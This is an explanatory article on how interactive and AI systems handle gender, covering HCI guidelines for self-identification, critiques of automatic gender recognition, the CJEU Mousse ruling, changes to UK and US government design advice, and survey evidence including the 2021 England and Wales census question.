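# Handling gender in interactive and AI systems: self-identification, non-binary options and automatic gender recognition

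## What the guidance says and where it came from

Many computer systems record their users' gender, and some infer it. A clinic asks for it on an intake form, a social network stores it in a profile, and an advertising screen with a camera may estimate it from a face. Since 2018, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them, have published guidance on how systems should handle gender. They advise designers to let people state their own gender, to offer more than two answers, to measure the body directly when physical traits matter, and not to infer gender from faces, voices or names. This advice depends on a few terms that people often confuse in everyday speech.

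### Terms

Sex is the classification of a person as male or female by bodily characteristics. The University of Texas at Austin's *Gender Identity and Sex* lists reproductive organs, chromosomes and hormones among these characteristics. Hospitals usually record sex at birth. Intersex people have characteristics that do not match the usual criteria for either sex, and they may have any gender.

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Gender expression is how a person presents through clothing, hair, voice and manner. A person's expression may not match what others expect from their identity. For example, a woman may have short hair and a deep voice and wear suits. *Best Practices for Collecting Gender and Sex Data* (2021) therefore warns that nobody can reliably infer identity from expression.

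Trans people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and cis people do not. Non-binary people have a gender that is not exclusively man or woman. Many of them also call themselves trans, but many trans people are men or women. *Revisiting Gendered Web Forms* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that "non-binary" covers several more specific genders, including agender (having no gender) and genderfluid (moving between genders). Misgendering someone means referring to them, or classifying them, as a gender that is not theirs, intentionally or not. A compulsory form that offers only "man" and "woman" misgenders every non-binary person who fills it in.

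Researchers have often left such terms undefined. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (2022) reviewed experiments in which robots had a male or female voice, name or face, and found that 91% of the papers did not define gender. One team that did explain its usage treated "gender" as a synonym for biological sex, and admitted that this was overly simplistic but convenient.

### The traditional model and its alternative

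*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) described the model of gender that HCI researchers had mostly adopted from Western culture. In this model, a person's gender follows from their sex, so it is binary (everyone is either a man or a woman) and immutable (nobody moves from one category to the other). It is also physiological, meaning that other people can read it from the body, at birth from the genitals and later from features such as bone structure and hair.

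Each property makes a design decision look harmless. If gender is binary, a form needs only two options. If it never changes, a database needs no way to edit it. If it is visible on the body, software can identify it from a photograph without asking anyone. Automatic gender recognition (AGR), software that assigns a gender to a person from a face, body, voice or other trace, depends on the third property and has usually been built on the other two as well.

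Keyes argued that the model is wrong even as biology, because intersex people do not fit its two categories. It has no place for trans people. It also misdescribes how people judge one another's gender day to day. Sociologists who study these judgments have found that people rely on posture, dress and vocal cues, then cite physical features to justify a conclusion already reached. The model is not universal either. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues point to long histories of third and non-binary genders outside the West.

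Gender theorists have proposed several replacements. They disagree about what gender is and how it arises, but Keyes found broad agreement that it is not binary, fixed or inherently tied to the body. If no outward sign settles a person's gender, designers have to decide what a system should record, and the guidance recommends recording whatever the person says. *The Nonbinary Fraction* (2019), a paper on gender equity in astronomy, is unusually firm on this point. It discourages gathering gender data by any means except voluntary self-identification and "doubly discourage[s]" automated classification.

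This is a rule about evidence, and a designer can follow it without holding any particular theory of gender. It is hard to apply when the person cannot be asked. Library cataloguers, for instance, record the gender of authors they will never meet. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) describes a cataloguing task force's recommendations for this case. If an author has not stated a gender, cataloguers may rely on clear indications in sources close to the author, such as the pronouns in the author's own biography, but not on a name or a photograph. Even the pronoun rule is open to question, because pronouns show only how someone wishes to be referred to, and the University of Utah advises writers not to assume that they reveal how a person identifies.

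### From critique to guidelines

HCI researchers had studied gender for years before this guidance appeared, but mostly by comparing men with women. They asked, for example, whether a program suited men's typical ways of exploring software better than women's. Stumpf, Peters and colleagues reported in *Gender-Inclusive HCI Research and Design* (2020) that the large majority of relevant work still took a binary view, and their own review had to follow it.

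Two critiques from 2011 challenged that starting point. Rode's *A theoretical agenda for feminist HCI* proposed three bodies of theory that could overturn the field's assumptions about gender. In a passage quoted by Keyes, Rode observed that existing models "assume gender is stagnant and based on physiology". Kannabiran criticised the field's "pronounced silence about the existence of non-binary genders" and showed how Facebook's design shut non-binary users out of parts of the site. That silence continued, according to a 2017 study cited by Keyes, in which Schlesinger and colleagues searched all the proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, and found three papers focused on trans users and none centred on non-binary users.

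Theory of this kind gave designers little to act on. According to *Searching for Structure*, Breslin and Wadhwa complained in 2018 that feminist frameworks for HCI had not explained how to carry out the design work they called for. The Change Is Coming blog post *Gender HCI, Feminist HCI, Post-Colonial Computing, Anti-Oppressive Design, and Design Justice* (2016, updated 2018) describes a related problem. Software engineers its author met at conferences had usually never heard of the research.

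The more practical work began in 2018 with two critiques of automatic gender recognition. Keyes read the technical papers and concluded that their treatment of gender excluded trans people. Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed trans people and found that their attitudes to the technology were overwhelmingly negative.

A guide to survey questions followed in 2019, prompted by problems with an application form. In 2015 Katta Spiel, a non-binary researcher, applied to be a student volunteer at CHI and found that the form offered only "male" and "female". The organisers added a third option, "other", but at first only to the web page and not to the database behind it, so Spiel had to write to them again. When a second non-binary applicant complained in 2018, the organisers could not alter the system sensibly, so they removed the question. They also changed the shirt sizes from women's and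 men's to tailored and straight-cut, since the cut was what they had needed to know.

Meanwhile Haimson, Lottridge and two co-authors had recommended asking people whether they were a man, a woman "and/or something else". Spiel wrote to object that "something else" still set non-binary people apart and made them sound like objects. The exchange led Spiel, Haimson and Lottridge to give up the idea of one question for every study. *How to Do Better with Gender on Surveys* (2019), which they wrote together, recommended an optional question with five answers for large samples and told researchers not to assume anything about participants' bodies from the answers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body behind CHI, changed its forms to match.

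*HCI Guidelines for Gender Equity and Inclusivity*, by Scheuerman, Spiel, Haimson, Hamidi and Branham, is the fullest statement of the guidance. The five include all three people who wrote the interview study and two of the three who wrote the survey guide. They released the guidelines on the web in 2018, and an academic repository added a record of them in October 2020. The guidelines are for writers and conference organisers as well as researchers, and they include a section on terminology.

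Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022), in *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?*, summarised the recommendations while drawing up reporting standards for research on human-robot interaction. On their account, researchers should:

- include trans and non-binary people in any definition of gender they use
- ask for gender with an open text box, particularly in smaller studies, and let each participant give more than one answer
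- allow the reported percentages to add up to more than 100
- avoid "other", both as an answer and as a category in the results
- write "woman" and "man" instead of "female" and "male", except in medical studies
- remove enough demographic detail before publication that nobody can recognise a trans participant, who could be in danger if identified.

An example makes the third item clearer. Suppose that in a study of ten people, five answer "woman", four answer "man" and one answers both "woman" and "non-binary". The researcher reports 60% women, 40% men and 10% non-binary, which adds up to 110%. To make the total 100%, the researcher would have to choose which of the last person's two answers to discard.

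These recommendations were based on theory and on their authors' knowledge of the communities concerned, with little direct testing at first. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, a group that includes two of the guidelines' authors, acknowledged this in 2021 and named two gaps. The advice on surveys was too general for someone building a web form, and it took little account of context, although a doctor's form and a dating app use gender for different purposes. To provide evidence, their study showed five versions of a form to 350 people.

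The guidance has nonetheless spread well beyond HCI. Swarthmore College's *Sex and Gender Data Collection Guidance* refers researchers in every discipline to the HCI guidelines for more detail, and *Much Ado About Gender* recommends them to people who build search and recommendation systems. Burtscher and Spiel (2021), in *Let's Talk about Gender*, instead developed a deck of cards to help practitioners notice where gender enters their work.

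### The dispute over sex and gender

People who accept all of the definitions above can still disagree about whether a system should record sex, gender or both.

Some hold that self-identified gender should be the default. For most purposes, such as writing to a customer or describing who tested a website, anatomy is irrelevant and asking about it is intrusive. Sex recorded at birth can also be a poor guide to an adult's body. Spiel and colleagues point out that bodies change over time, and that trans people who answer a gender question identically may have different physical characteristics. Some trans scholars, as summarized by Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, object to dividing sex from gender at all, because it separates the body from the mind when some trans people regard their own body and mind as aligned. On this view, a "sex" field beside a "gender" field brings back the classification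 that self-identification was supposed to replace.

Others hold that many services and statistics need data on sex, and that recording gender instead loses information. A cervical screening programme has to invite everyone who has a cervix, including trans men, who won't be invited if the register lists them only as "man". The effect on statistics depends on what is being counted. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 990 were recorded female at birth and 10 male. If a common trait occurs in 40% of female people and 50% of male people, including those ten raises the women's rate only from 40% to 40.1%. But if a rare outcome occurs in 1 in 1,000 female people and 50 in 1,000 male people, including them raises the women's rate by about half.

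That calculation assumes that trans women have the same rate as men, which may be false and is often the point in dispute. Neither a gender field alone nor a sex field alone can test this assumption. A sex field counts trans women together with men, so it hides any differences between them in health or treatment.

The Women's Liberation Front (2021), a campaign group, objects more broadly. It rejects the Trans Journalists Association's advice on reporting and presents its own terminology as the scientifically accurate alternative. The case for recording sex in health data does not depend on that claim, and the HCI researchers concede part of the case. Their guidelines make an exception for medical studies, and Spiel and colleagues allow a two-step question about sex recorded at birth and current gender where health data depend on sex characteristics. Stumpf and colleagues note that women's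 smaller average hand size can affect how they use a touchscreen phone, but in examples like this sex is a proxy for a measurement. Albert and Delano (2021), in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender*, argue that designers of body-composition scales should work towards dropping such proxies, though they expect this to take much basic research.

Many would therefore record sex and gender separately, and each only when there is a use for it. Swarthmore College's guidance, for example, treats the two as related but distinct. The college advises researchers not to collect either by habit, and suggests asking about the particular aspect of sex that matters, such as hormone status. Support for separate records comes from trans people as well as their critics. Australia's Trans Health Research Group, whose guidelines come from a mostly trans team, bases its recommendations on a 2020 standard from the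 national statistics bureau that lists sex and gender as separate variables.

Recording both can reveal that someone is trans, a risk that a single gender question avoids. Swarthmore's sample survey wording limits this risk by promising not to report any write-in category with fewer than five respondents and to delete individual answers after the analysis. *The Nonbinary Fraction* also recommends letting people skip such questions entirely, because even ticking "prefer not to disclose" reveals too much for some respondents.

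## Deciding whether a system needs gender at all

Before choosing the answers to a gender question, a designer has to decide whether to ask it. Loughborough University, in *Data gathering*, points out that people easily come to see such a question as "standard", and reminds its staff and students that UK data protection law lets them collect only the personal data a task requires. The decision takes three steps:

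1. Name the purpose, by writing down what the system will do differently depending on the answer. "To understand our users" is too vague to pass.
2. Name the variable that serves the purpose. It may turn out to be a shirt size, a form of address or the entry on a passport.
3. Ask for gender only if gender is that variable.

### Keyes's two questions

Keyes suggested that designers of anything gendered ask whether it has to be gendered and, if so, how it can make room for a wide range of people. Keyes's example is a building with men's and women's bathrooms, where engineers had proposed cameras that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes would first ask whether bathrooms open to everyone would suit more people. If the bathrooms must be gendered, the design should include somewhere for non-binary people and take account of the hostility that trans men and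 women meet in such places. Similarly, a clothing website can sort its stock by type of garment instead of sending everyone through a "Men" or "Women" menu.

The other question is whether gender is the best variable for the designer's aim. Some engineers proposed billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes replied that gender was only a proxy for what makes people buy things, which advertisers can often estimate more directly. Many advertisers had already begun to target people by interests or behaviour. Keyes admitted that this helps but does not rid tracking of its assumptions about gender.

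A variable that is more exact than gender may also be more intrusive, such as a record of everything a person has browsed. A shop can avoid collecting either gender or browsing history by letting customers choose which products they want to hear about.

### What to ask for

For most common purposes, gender is not the variable to ask for.

A service usually needs only a name to address someone. In *Ask users for Gender or sex*, the GOV.UK Design System team, which publishes shared design advice for British government websites, told services to call the user "you" where possible and to use a name or "they" for a second person, such as a joint applicant. It also warned them never to guess gender from a title. Titles like "Dr" and "Rev" have no gender, and people can change their title by deed poll. If staff will discuss the person with one another, they may need pronouns, which the form can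 ask for.

For clothing, the useful variable is a size or a body measurement. For advertising, it is what the person wants to see.

A legal record should give the sex or gender shown on the relevant document. In *Ask users for their sex or gender*, the Home Office advises its designers to ask for sex when a service has to check someone's identity against a document, and to look up which options that document allows. A label such as "Sex, as shown on your passport" makes clear what to enter. The answer may not match the person's gender, so the service should not reuse it to choose a greeting.

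Health records serve several purposes, so one field is rarely enough. According to the NHS's *Release notes* for a patient record standard, updated in July 2026, the health service removed the items "gender" and "sex" after a consultation and replaced them with separate items, including sex at birth, gender identity and pronouns.

Systems that match people sometimes need to know their gender. Many users of a dating site look for partners of a particular gender, so the site has to know each member's gender as well as whom they want to meet. In other cases, the system only needs to know a person's preference. For example, the Home Office records whether someone wants an interviewer of a particular gender, and it can do this without asking for the person's own gender.

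Monitoring discrimination is the clearest case for asking about gender itself. An employer that wants to know whether it promotes women as often as men, or whether it turns away non-binary applicants, has to compare people by gender.

Even here the law may require data on sex rather than gender. Since May 2026, official guidance has told British employers to base gender pay gap reports on employees' biological sex (Meyer and Larter, *Gender pay gap reporting*, 2026). The guidance follows the Supreme Court's April 2025 ruling in *For Women Scotland* that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. An employer that also wants to know how it treats its non-binary staff will have to ask about gender separately. The Office for Statistics Regulation asks statisticians to be clear about what they are collecting and why (*Collecting and reporting data about sex and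 gender identity in official statistics*, 2024), which is useful advice in such cases.

### The Mousse judgment

In January 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied a similar test to online train ticket sales. SNCF Connect, which sells tickets for the French railways, made every online customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an LGBT+ association, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2021. SCL's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) reports that the CNIL had rejected the complaint by the end of 2021. Mousse appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

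The GDPR requirements that mattered most were data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, and the need for a legal basis for using those data. The Court considered two possible legal bases.

One justification for collecting customers' titles was that SNCF Connect needed them to carry out its contracts. That would require the titles to be objectively indispensable to the contract. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), they are not, particularly when a company uses them to personalise its commercial messages. A company can transport passengers without knowing their titles, and it can use a polite, gender-neutral greeting for everyone.

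The other possible basis was the company's legitimate interest in communicating with its customers. The Court set three conditions: the company must have told customers about this interest when it collected the data, it must use only strictly necessary data, and the customers' rights must not outweigh its interest. On the last condition, the Court pointed to the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. It added that customers' right to object later does not affect whether the data were necessary.

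According to Particle's *France's Council of State prohibits mandatory use of Mr or Ms*, the Court accepted that services such as women-only compartments on sleeper trains might justify collecting some data on gender, but not from every customer. The Council of State then ruled against SNCF Connect's blanket requirement.

According to Bristows' *CJEU decides no need for your title on your train ticket*, the Court rejected the argument that a company needs a customer's title to sell a ticket. The judgment does not ban titles, and an optional title box is a different case. Adding a third option to the compulsory field would not have solved SNCF Connect's problem, because the company would still have been collecting information it did not need.

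### A ticket site, field by field

Suppose a rail company asks one compulsory question, "Mr or Ms?", and uses the answer for every purpose in the table below. A designer can consider each use separately.

| Use of the answer | What the company needs | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting in emails | A name | "What should we call you?" |
| Special offers | The customer's interests | Which routes or offers they want to hear about, if any |
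| Women-only sleeper compartment | A choice of compartment | "Women-only or mixed?", shown only for sleeper trains |
| Passport details for a border check | The entry on the document | "Sex, as shown on your passport", only on routes where the law requires it |
| Discount for women | Whether the customer qualifies | A discounted ticket that the customer can select |
| Checking for unequal treatment | Gender, and sex if the law requires it | Optional questions after the purchase |

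Someone buying an ordinary daytime ticket no longer has to answer a question about gender. The company still has to decide who may use the women-only compartment, and whether its rule refers to sex or gender. It should check the local law and show the rule beside the option.

VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that, in March 2019, guessed riders' gender from their faces to give women a cheaper fare. A button for the discounted ticket would have let riders answer for themselves. Some men might have pressed it, but the lost revenue would have been small for a one-day promotion.

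### How official advice has changed

The GOV.UK page on gender or sex instructed services to ask the question only if they "genuinely cannot provide your service without this information". Services that did need to ask were to use "sex" for biological data, as in a medical service, and "gender" for everything else.

The Design System team removed that page in 2025, soon after the Supreme Court's ruling. In *Weeknote 30*, a personal blog post, a team member explained that another page already covered much of the same material. The team had planned the removal for some time but kept putting it off because gender was a "political football", until the ruling forced it to act. The writer was unhappy with both the ruling and the reason for the removal.

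Parallel Parliament's *Government Digital Service* (2025) records a minister's promise in November 2025 to review the design advice once the Equality and Human Rights Commission's new codes of practice were agreed. The revised code for services dates from August 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *EHRC's updated statutory code of practice now in force* (2026). In late November 2026, the Design System's *Sitemap* still listed no replacement page, only a page on equality information. The Design System team tells designers not to use that page for operational questions, so the team offers no general advice on when a service needs to ask about gender.

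Other organisations still use the old rule. South Gloucestershire Council's *Gender or sex* repeats it word for word, and the Gov.cy Design System's *Gender or sex*, from the government of Cyprus, adds that services should generally not ask. The Home Office says its public-facing services do not ask for gender.

The revised British code may give services another reason for caution. Sex Matters' *Sex is not "special category" data* quotes a paragraph from the version laid before Parliament in May 2026. It said that services should treat information about sex as special category data, which data protection law protects most strictly. Sex Matters, a group that campaigns for the recording of biological sex, calls this a mistake. It is right that the legal list of special categories does not mention sex, but the list does include health, and an answer about sex can reveal something about a person's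 health when combined with other information.

The U.S. Web Design System's *Create a user profile* used to give federal designers separate advice on gender identity and sex, and told them to ask about gender identity only if they needed it. In February 2025 the team removed the gender identity advice to comply with an executive order from President Trump. Federal designers may now offer only "Male" and "Female", with no "X". The advice still tells them to ask for sex only if they need it.

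The American team also rules out "prefer not to answer" and advises anyone thinking of adding it to consider whether the question is needed at all. This is good advice for operational questions, since a service that works for people who decline to answer can probably do without the answer. It does not suit monitoring, where the answers can be useful collectively even though no single one is essential.

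### Finding unequal treatment without a compulsory question

Critics of data minimisation object that organisations can't detect unequal treatment without collecting the relevant data. If the rail company stops recording gender, it can no longer check whether it refuses refunds to women more often than to men. Discrimination would then be harder to prove, which might suit the company.

The usual reply is to collect the information separately and let people decline. *Ask users for Equality information*, from the GOV.UK Design System team, shows how to do this. After a person finishes an application, the service confirms that it has received it. The service then explains why it would like to ask some equality questions, says that the answers will not affect the application, and offers a button to skip all the questions. The team is still looking for evidence that this placement works and that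 people understand how these questions differ from those in the application.

People answer before they know the result, so a refusal cannot influence who chooses to respond. The team does not mention this advantage of the timing.

Keeping the answers separate makes the analysis harder, though, because the rail company must still connect each answer to the outcome of the refund claim. Otherwise it will learn who applied but not who was refused. It can link the two with a code that the staff who decide claims cannot use to look up the answers.

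Optional questions also leave gaps. People who distrust the company may be the most likely both to skip the questions and to have been treated badly. Some groups may also be too small to compare reliably. Suppose 1,000 people claim refunds, half of them answer the questions, and 1% of those are non-binary. That gives the company five non-binary respondents. If it refuses a fifth of all claims, it should expect to refuse one of the five, and a second refusal could easily be chance. To tell whether it was treating non-binary customers differently, it would need to combine several years of answers or pool its data with other companies that use the same categories.

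## Asking people for their gender

Most people can answer a question about their gender in almost any wording. Bad wording causes problems for only a small number of people, but they are often the people it is most important for a survey to count correctly. A few wrong answers can also badly distort the results for a small group.

### The question recommended in 2019

Spiel and colleagues designed their question for large HCI surveys. It asks "What is your gender?" and offers five checkboxes:

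- woman
- man
- non-binary
- prefer not to disclose
- prefer to self-describe (ticking this opens a text box)

The question is optional. Some people are still working out their gender or present differently in different settings, and having to commit to an answer can distress them. If they abandon the survey at that point, the researcher loses the rest of their answers too.

A gender question can let respondents tick more than one box, but many web forms use radio buttons, which allow only one choice. In *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), a study of non-binary people who use speech-generating devices, participants could tick every gender that applied. One ticked man, non-binary, genderqueer (a broad term for genders outside the usual two) and genderfluid.

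Spiel and colleagues' list of gender options is a compromise. More boxes would name more people's genders, and a text box alone would let everyone use their own words, but somebody has to sort written answers by hand. The researchers gave "non-binary" its own box so that at least one gender besides woman and man would appear as an ordinary answer.

A "Prefer not to disclose" option lets people decline openly and helps the researcher tell a refusal from an overlooked question. Ideally, ticking it disables the other boxes. Most survey software could not do this in 2019, so the advice was to ignore any other boxes ticked with it.

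The last option opens a text box that people may leave empty. If the software cannot attach a box to an option, a separate question underneath can invite people to elaborate.

The list does not include "other", which Spiel and colleagues said places people outside an assumed normal group. At CHI 2018, "other" appeared in place of pronouns on the name badges of attendees who had chosen not to share theirs. The list also leaves out "something else", which Spiel had objected to. "Not listed" is better than either because it makes clear that the list is incomplete.

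### Other ways to ask

A single text box suits small studies and communities whose members use many different words for gender. Cordero and colleagues also prefer it for larger groups, since a spreadsheet can count identical answers. Swarthmore College reports that the text box adds little work in studies of several hundred people.

A text box for gender can draw hostile answers from people who reject the question. In *"Genderfluid" or "Attack Helicopter"* (2018), Jaroszewski, Lottridge, Haimson and Quehl described two surveys with thousands of respondents, hundreds of whom gave their gender as something other than simply "woman" or "man". "Attack helicopter" is a stock joke used to mock non-binary people. According to the abstract, users of the blogging site Tumblr gave a rich set of gender identities and very few hostile answers, while the proportions were reversed among people who played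 online fantasy football. Spiel and colleagues recalled that hundreds of the players had answered aggressively, some with personal attacks on the researchers.

The 2019 question hides its text box partly to discourage such answers, but hiding the box won't stop people who have set out to disrupt a survey. In *Attack Helicopters and White Supremacy*, Haverkamp, Johnson and colleagues classed 50 of the 349 responses to their questionnaire (about 14%) as malicious. The questionnaire was for transgender and gender-nonconforming students in engineering and computer science, so its subject may have attracted them.

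Hostile answers are much rarer in surveys of the general public. *Measuring Transgender and Nonbinary Identities in Online Surveys* (Albaugh, Harell and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2021 Canadian Election Study, which offered "a man", "a woman", "non-binary" and "another gender, please specify". Only 33 of its 20,968 respondents wrote something in. Fourteen of them gave an ordinary male or female answer, sometimes with a complaint about political correctness. Nine named another gender, such as agender, and ten wrote something unusable, a loss that does little harm in a survey of this size.

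That Canadian question is a single-choice list, which suits an analysis that needs exactly one category per person if the categories do not overlap. In 2019 the same study had offered "a man", "a woman" and "Other (e.g. Trans, non-binary, two-spirit, etc.)". (Two-Spirit is a term that some Indigenous people in North America use.) Those categories overlap, so a trans woman had to choose between saying she was a woman and saying she was trans.

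The share of respondents counted as neither men nor women was 0.8% in 2019 and 0.5% in 2021, when trans status had been moved to a separate question. Albaugh and colleagues used the 2021 answers to predict what people with similar characteristics would have said in 2019. They estimated that about 55% of the 2019 "Other" group, and at least 44%, were trans men and women. They relied on a statistical model because only six people in that group had said in their own words which they were, but the estimate still gives good reason to keep "trans" out of a list of genders.

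A two-step question asks separately for sex recorded at birth and current gender. Someone who answers "female" and then "man" counts as a trans man, whether or not he uses that term. Spiel and colleagues allow this format in health research and in studies of trans people. The format asks everyone for more information than most studies need, and it can reveal who is trans.

The 2021 Canadian study used a variant that asks "Are you transgender?" after the gender question. This avoids asking what people were assigned at birth, but it misses those who do not call themselves transgender. Both questions appeared on one page, so trans men and women could see before answering the first that the second would let them say they were trans.

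A researcher can also combine a text box with a list. Swarthmore College describes a version in which participants first write their gender in their own words and then choose which category they want to be in for the analysis. An agender participant, for example, might write "agender" and choose "non-binary". This takes longer, but it lets participants choose their own category instead of having a researcher assign one later.

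### Reactions to five web forms

Scheuerman and colleagues made the fullest comparison of formats. They recruited 350 participants through social media and groups for trans people. Of these, 212 were non-binary and 138 were men or women, 37 of them trans. Each participant imagined signing up for a doctor's office, a social network or a dating app, chosen at random, and then saw all five forms. The researchers at first required participants to fill in every form, but dropped this requirement after a non-binary colleague pointed out that it made people choose categories that might harm them.

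Participants said whether they would complete each form if the service required it. The table gives the share of non-binary participants who would refuse.

| Form | Doctor | Social network | Dating app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 21% | 51% | 78% |
| Male, female or other | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Male, female or something else (with text box) | 3% | 18% | 28% |
| Text box only | 6% | 10% | 9% |
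| Tick all that apply, from seven options | 2% | 10% | 10% |

People will fill in a form they dislike when they need the service. No non-binary participant refused to answer a question offering "male, female or other" at the doctor's, but fewer than 5% thought it was the best of the five question formats. A clinic therefore can't conclude from a high completion rate that its patients are happy with the question.

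Non-binary participants most often chose the text box for all three services, giving it between 49% and 61% of their votes, and the tick-all list came second. Men and women also preferred the text box, except on the dating app, where they preferred the list. One participant pointed out that free text could make matching impossible.

The list had faults that may have lost it votes. It separated "transgender (male-to-female)" from "female", which some participants took to mean that trans women were not women. It treated "intersex" as a gender and included "other". Scheuerman and colleagues proposed a revision that begins with "Woman / Female (Cis or Trans)" and "Man / Male (Cis or Trans)", adds "unsure / questioning" and puts trans status in a separate question. They did not test this revision, the 2019 question or any two-step question.

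Participants also explained why they disliked the catch-all options, and one called "something else" dehumanizing. Fewer non-binary people refused it than refused "other" on the dating app, but that form also had a text box, so the study can't show which wording people minded less.

In a study of gender forms, between 61% and 77% of the men and women chose the male-or-female form as the worst. The participants had volunteered, however, and the researchers acknowledged that people hostile to trans and non-binary people had probably not taken part. Most participants lived in the United States. Finding out how the general public reacts would require a broader sample.

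### Effects on other respondents

Survey organisations have worried that a non-binary option will annoy other respondents. *The Case for Non-Binary Gender Questions in Surveys* (Medeiros, Forest and Öhberg, 2019) tested this with about 1,000 people in the United States, about 1,000 in Canada and 1,200 in Sweden. A random half saw only "male" and "female", while the rest also saw "other". Immediately afterwards, the last question asked them to rate the survey from 0 to 100, so any irritation would still be fresh.

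Average ratings did not differ between surveys with and without the third option in any of the three countries, and the researchers found no negative reaction among conservatives or older people. Americans who supported neither main party and Swedes who supported the Feminist Initiative rated the survey higher when it included the third option. With so many groups compared, one such difference could be due to chance, but the Swedish result is plausible because some of that party's candidates had refused to answer an earlier survey over its binary gender question.

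The experiment provides almost no evidence on how well the option served non-binary people, since only two participants across all three countries chose it. It also can't show whether the question made people quit, because it came near the end. The Canadian Election Study is more helpful on that point because its gender question came at the start. Albaugh and colleagues found that only 16 people dropped out before completing the gender and transgender questions, while 21 left at the next question, about their province.

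Asking aloud is harder than asking on a screen. Interviewers who visit people at home have traditionally recorded gender from appearance, and a person who has never heard the question may think that something about them prompted it. Castorena, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender in Comparative Survey Research*, developed a version of the question for face-to-face surveys in Latin America and the Caribbean. They first tried "could you please tell me your gender?" on 20 people in Guatemala, and eight reacted with discomfort, surprise or laughter, or with concern about how others would feel. They then changed "tell me" to "confirm", and three of ten other people showed discomfort. The samples are too small to prove an improvement, but the interviewers found the second version easier to ask.

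The researchers asked 34,459 people in 22 countries for their gender, after interviewers had noted their own impression of it. The impression was wrong or missing for 200 people (0.6%), but 488 (1.4%) did not answer the question, so asking lost more data than it corrected. Far more people, about 13%, did not answer the question about income. A survey could fill the gaps with interviewers' impressions, but it would then be recording guesses about people who had chosen not to say.

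In five of the countries, including socially conservative Honduras and El Salvador, the team randomly put the question at the beginning or the end of the survey. Asking it early did not make people more likely to quit or skip other questions. In Argentina, though, asking it early widened the gap between younger and older people on four questions about LGBTQ+ rights, and it did the same on one question each in Brazil and Chile. Younger people expressed more support after hearing the question, and older people expressed less. Surveys that measure such attitudes should probably ask about gender afterwards.

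### Differences between countries

The share of people who give a gender other than man or woman varies widely between countries. In the survey by Castorena and colleagues, 0.11% did so. In a 2016 Swedish survey that Medeiros and colleagues cite, 0.21% used the write-in option, and in the 2021 Canadian study the figure was about 0.5%. These figures do not show how many non-binary people live in each country, because the surveys worded the question differently and telling a stranger at the door is not the same as ticking a box alone. Castorena and colleagues advise against assuming that their question will work where the law or the neighbours may punish an honest answer.

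Official wording also varies, as *Measuring the growth of gender inclusive surveys around the world*, by Padgett, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), shows. India's census has offered "other" since 2011. Canada's 2021 census asked for sex at birth and then gender, with a space to write in a gender, and Australia's statistical standards recommend a "non-binary" option. India's census thus uses the word that Spiel and colleagues wanted to remove from HCI surveys, though they recommended their own list only for the Western settings they knew.

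### The 2021 census of England and Wales

Language can also cause problems within a single country. In 2021 the census of England and Wales asked people aged 16 and over a voluntary question: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at ..." Respondents could answer "yes", or answer "no" and write in their gender identity. The Office for National Statistics (2023), which runs the census, reported that 262,000 people, or 0.5%, had a gender identity different from their sex registered at birth.

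Michael Biggs, a sociologist at Oxford, thought the census results implausible as soon as they appeared. He pointed out in the *Spectator* that the London boroughs of Newham and Brent seemed to have a higher proportion of trans people than Brighton or Oxford. Both boroughs have many residents born abroad. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, people whose main language was not English or Welsh made up 29% of those recorded as trans. *How the trans lobby hijacked the Census* (2023), in the opinion magazine spiked, noted that they were only about 10% of the population.

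Biggs concluded that many people had misunderstood the question. To answer it, a person has to distinguish gender from sex, recall what "registered at birth" refers to and compare their gender with their registered sex. The question never uses the word "trans", so nothing tells someone who misreads it what answering "no" will mean. In *Counting transgender people in Britain*, a personal web page about the research, Biggs traces the wording to a transgender campaigning organisation in 2007 and contrasts it with the question in Scotland's 2022 census, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?"

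If even a small share of people misread such a question, the count of trans people can be far too high. If 500 of 100,000 people are trans and 0.5% of the other 99,500 answer "no" by mistake, they add about 498 false cases. Even if every trans person answers correctly, the census then counts about 998 people as trans, almost twice the true number, and about half of them are not trans. Mistakes by trans people would not cancel this out, because the same error rate would remove only two or three of the 500.

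The real error rate in England and Wales was probably lower than this, since the census recorded only 0.5% of people as trans. But if one person in a thousand misread the question, that would account for about a fifth of the people recorded as trans. The problem is worse in places where many people have weak English. If a borough of 100,000 had 20,000 residents with weak English and 1% of them misread the question, they alone would add 200 false cases, enough to push the borough well up a national ranking.

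The Office for National Statistics defended its figures in November 2023. It accepted that some patterns were consistent with misunderstanding, but said it could not tell whether the total was too high or too low, partly because some people had skipped the question. It also said the figures were broadly consistent with the GP Patient Survey, a survey of people registered with family doctors. But as Biggs points out, the GP survey used the same question. This weakens the comparison, because people could have misread the question in both surveys.

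Scotland's results, released in June 2024, changed the Office for National Statistics' position. That September it asked the Office for Statistics Regulation to stop treating the estimates as accredited official statistics. The regulator's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) agreed, and found that the question "did not work as intended". It criticised the ONS for being defensive, but found no evidence for some critics' claim that interest groups had captured it. Neither body had recognised the risk of misunderstanding while preparing the census.

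The regulator judged that the national figure of "1 in 200" was in line with other sources, including the Scottish census, and was unlikely to be materially misleading. It had much less confidence in the figures for local areas. Both findings can be true because trans people who skipped the question or answered "yes" may have offset some of the false cases nationally, while the false cases were concentrated in certain places.

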